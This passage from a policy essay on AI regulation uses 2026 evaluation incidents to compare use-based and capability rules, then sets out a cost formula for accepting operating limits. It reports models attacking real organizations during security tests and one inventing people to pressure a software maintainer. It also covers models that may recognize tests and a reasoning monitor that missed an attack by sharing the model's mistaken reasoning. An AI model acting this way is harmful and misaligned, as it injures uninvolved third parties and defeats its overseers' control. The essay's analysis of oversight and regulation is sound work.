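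A rule on use fits this kind of harm much better, because public benefits obviously belong on a list of sensitive uses. But the rule has to cover simple software. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, the Act shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, which describes Robodebt fairly well. Colorado's law seems safer, since it covers technology that processes personal data to influence important decisions. A legislature that wants to protect benefit claimants should therefore define the decision carefully and worry less about whether the software counts as AI.

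### When harm comes before any declared use

Use-based rules apply only when someone puts a system to a use that the law covers, so they can miss harm that occurs before then. In 2026, several AI models broke into real organizations' computers while their developers and others were still testing them.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In August the company found a fourth, from January.

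| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and carried on |
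| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth by September |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran one security challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. The report counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged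 that several cases came close to causing it.

A law on hiring, lending or medical uses wouldn't have covered any of this. A law based on intent, such as Texas's, wouldn't have helped much either, because nobody at Anthropic or AISI wanted to attack a stranger. The models were trying to finish the exercises they had been given. Supporters of use-based rules could add "security testing" to the list of sensitive uses. That would be sensible, but it would come after these incidents, and the next one might occur during some other kind of internal work.

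Capability rules could have handled these incidents better than use-based rules, because they could have required Anthropic to isolate Mythos 5 before anyone tested it. But they also lead to more tests of this kind, since testers have to turn the safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests therefore needs to regulate where they take place.

Capability is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested whether eight models would attack outsiders during 100 simulated security challenges. Any sensible capability threshold would put Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in the same class, but Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent.

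The successor may not be better behaved. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from models recognizing the test. By contrast, attempts to deliver malicious code rose across OpenAI's models, from none with GPT-5.5 to 7 percent of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But Astra usually wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

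### When the danger is outside the company

Rules for large developers would have covered Anthropic, but an outside firm, Irregular, built the tests in which Anthropic's models escaped. AISI is a government body, not a developer. Others in this debate tend to rely on it as an inspector, and developers trusted it enough to let it switch off their filters. A law that applied only to companies spending $1 billion a year on AI research would not directly cover Irregular or AISI.

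The developer can pass its duties on by contract. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. A regulator could require such terms, so that the rules apply to whoever runs the model. This would work for a few known partners, but not for a small firm that builds its own dangerous model or for anyone who downloads open weights.

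### When limits are misconfigured or misjudged

Anthropic's tests were supposed to have a simple and absolute operating limit: the model couldn't reach the internet. The models were told this, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and neither company knew. An inspector could have found the fault in a minute by trying to load an outside web page from the test machine.

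The episode lasted for months. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic began looking only in late July, after another company's models had caused trouble. Its first search missed the January case. The two affected organizations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything wrong. The episode resembles the case of the gas sites whose permits assumed, without adequate measurement, that a combustion device destroyed 95 percent of the vapors.

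Telling a model about a limit doesn't create the limit, and in this case it probably made matters worse. A model told that it has no internet access can assume that any real company it comes across is simulated. In July, Anthropic relied heavily on this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

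In AISI's replays of its own case, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's working notes to include 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they sampled. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A regulator shouldn't count an instruction to a model as an operating limit, just as an air agency wouldn't count a sign asking operators to run their generators less.

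When Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, those that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The model and the monitor would have made the same error. Two safeguards that can fail for the same reason give much less protection than two independent ones, so a permit that requires both should specify how they differ.

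AISI made an error of judgment, because its staff had left the internet connection open on purpose. The models needed to download tools, and testing them offline may understate what a real attacker could do with them. The institute had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. The task instructions also contained a mistake that, in some runs, made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means.

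An air permit seldom goes out of date in this way. Forty generators with a cap on their hours emit about as much in their tenth year as in their first, if someone maintains them. But a limit on an AI system can stay the same while the model behind it becomes able to do far more with the access the limit allows. An AI permit should therefore lapse when the developer switches to a stronger model, until someone has checked the old limits against the new model's abilities.

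Both organizations had a faulty limit, but AISI noticed its problem after three days, while the other organization took months. The unsanctioned actions at AISI began on July 25. Its security staff noticed strange traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI was monitoring its network, but not the tests themselves. Its October summary (AISI, 2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

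### A rule for accepting a limit

Every operating limit can fail, so a regulator has to decide how much risk of failure is worth accepting in return for lighter rules. A simple comparison of costs gives a starting point. Let *C* be the yearly cost of full regulation, *M* the yearly cost of monitoring a limit, *p* the chance each year that the limit fails without anyone noticing in time, and *H* the harm if that happens. The regulator should accept the limit when

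*M* + *pH* < *C*

Suppose full regulation costs 10, monitoring costs 1 and an undetected failure would do harm of 1,000, all in millions of dollars. The limit is worth accepting if 1 + 1,000*p* is less than 10, which means that *p* must be below 0.009, or 0.9 percent a year. The break-even point depends heavily on the harm:

| Harm from an undetected failure ($ million) | Highest acceptable chance of failure per year |
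|---|---|
| 100 | 9 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.9 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.09 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.009 percent |

The formula also shows when better monitoring is worth its cost. If monitoring costs 1 and a limit has a 2 percent chance of failing, the total cost is 1 + 20 = 21, and the regulator should refuse the limit. If spending 3 on monitoring cuts the chance to 0.5 percent, the total falls to 3 + 5 = 8, and the limit becomes worth accepting.

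The rule assumes that full regulation never fails, which is too generous. If full regulation would still leave a chance *q* of the same harm, the regulator should compare *p* − *q* with 0.9 percent. A limit that fails 2 percent of the time may be acceptable if full regulation fails 1.5 percent of the time.

#### Uncertainty about the chance of failure

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows *p* for any AI safeguard. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a limit works very well, with *p* at 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, with *p* at 10 percent. The most likely value of *p* is far below the break-even point, but the average is about 1.1 percent, which is above it. The regulator should therefore refuse the limit or pay to find out whether the flaw exists. Anthropic's open connection was such a flaw, and checking for it would have cost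 almost nothing.

Regulators won't soon learn from experience whether *p* is below 0.9 percent. To be 95 percent confident that it is, they would need to see about 330 years of operation without a failure, added up across all permits. Five developers with one permit each would take 66 years to reach that total. The more than 27,000 synthetic minor sources in the United States reach it in less than a week, although the audits showed that agencies often don't collect the evidence.

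The period over which failures are counted also matters. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The chance of harm in any one run was low, but the company carried out enough runs for it to happen six times. A developer can make almost any limit look acceptable by quoting the chance of failure per run when the harm adds up over a year.

For reasons like these, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using risk estimates to inform decisions, but not as the sole basis of a strict rule. It also warns that such a rule would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The formula is probably most useful in reverse, to work out how reliable a limit would have to be. A regulator can then ask whether anyone has evidence that the limit is that reliable.

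#### Harm that nobody can undo

The rule treats a 0.9 percent chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $9 million. This makes sense for an insurer with thousands of similar policies, but not for a society facing a possible epidemic, because it can't average the outcome over many tries. Overly strict regulation is also easier to correct than a weak limit. A government can relax strict rules the next year, having lost some money and time, but no later rule can recover copies of a dangerous model that thieves made under a weak limit.

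Regulators of other dangerous industries often deal with this by setting a maximum probability for the worst outcomes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from safely continuing its flight and landing shouldn't occur more than once in a billion flight hours. An AI regulator could also set a maximum, and apply the cost comparison only to limits that would keep the probability below it. It would still have to measure such small probabilities, a problem aircraft engineers can partly solve by testing components whose behavior they understand.

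#### Who bears the cost

The formula adds up everyone's losses as if they all fell on one person. But the developer and its customers pay for full regulation, while much of the harm from a failed limit falls on people who never agreed to the trade-off, such as the software maintainer in AISI's test or the companies that Claude broke into.

This affects what a developer would choose if it could decide for itself. Suppose it expects to pay for only 5 percent of the harm, because victims can't trace the cause or can't afford to sue. Its expected loss from a failure is then 50 instead of 1,000, so it will prefer the limit as long as *p* is below 18 percent, twenty times the level that makes sense for society. It also has less reason to spend money on monitoring. Making developers liable for what their models do to outsiders, as the SAFE AI draft would, narrows the gap, but only up to what a company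 or its insurer can pay. The public bears the risk beyond that, which is a good reason for the regulator, not the developer, to estimate *p*.
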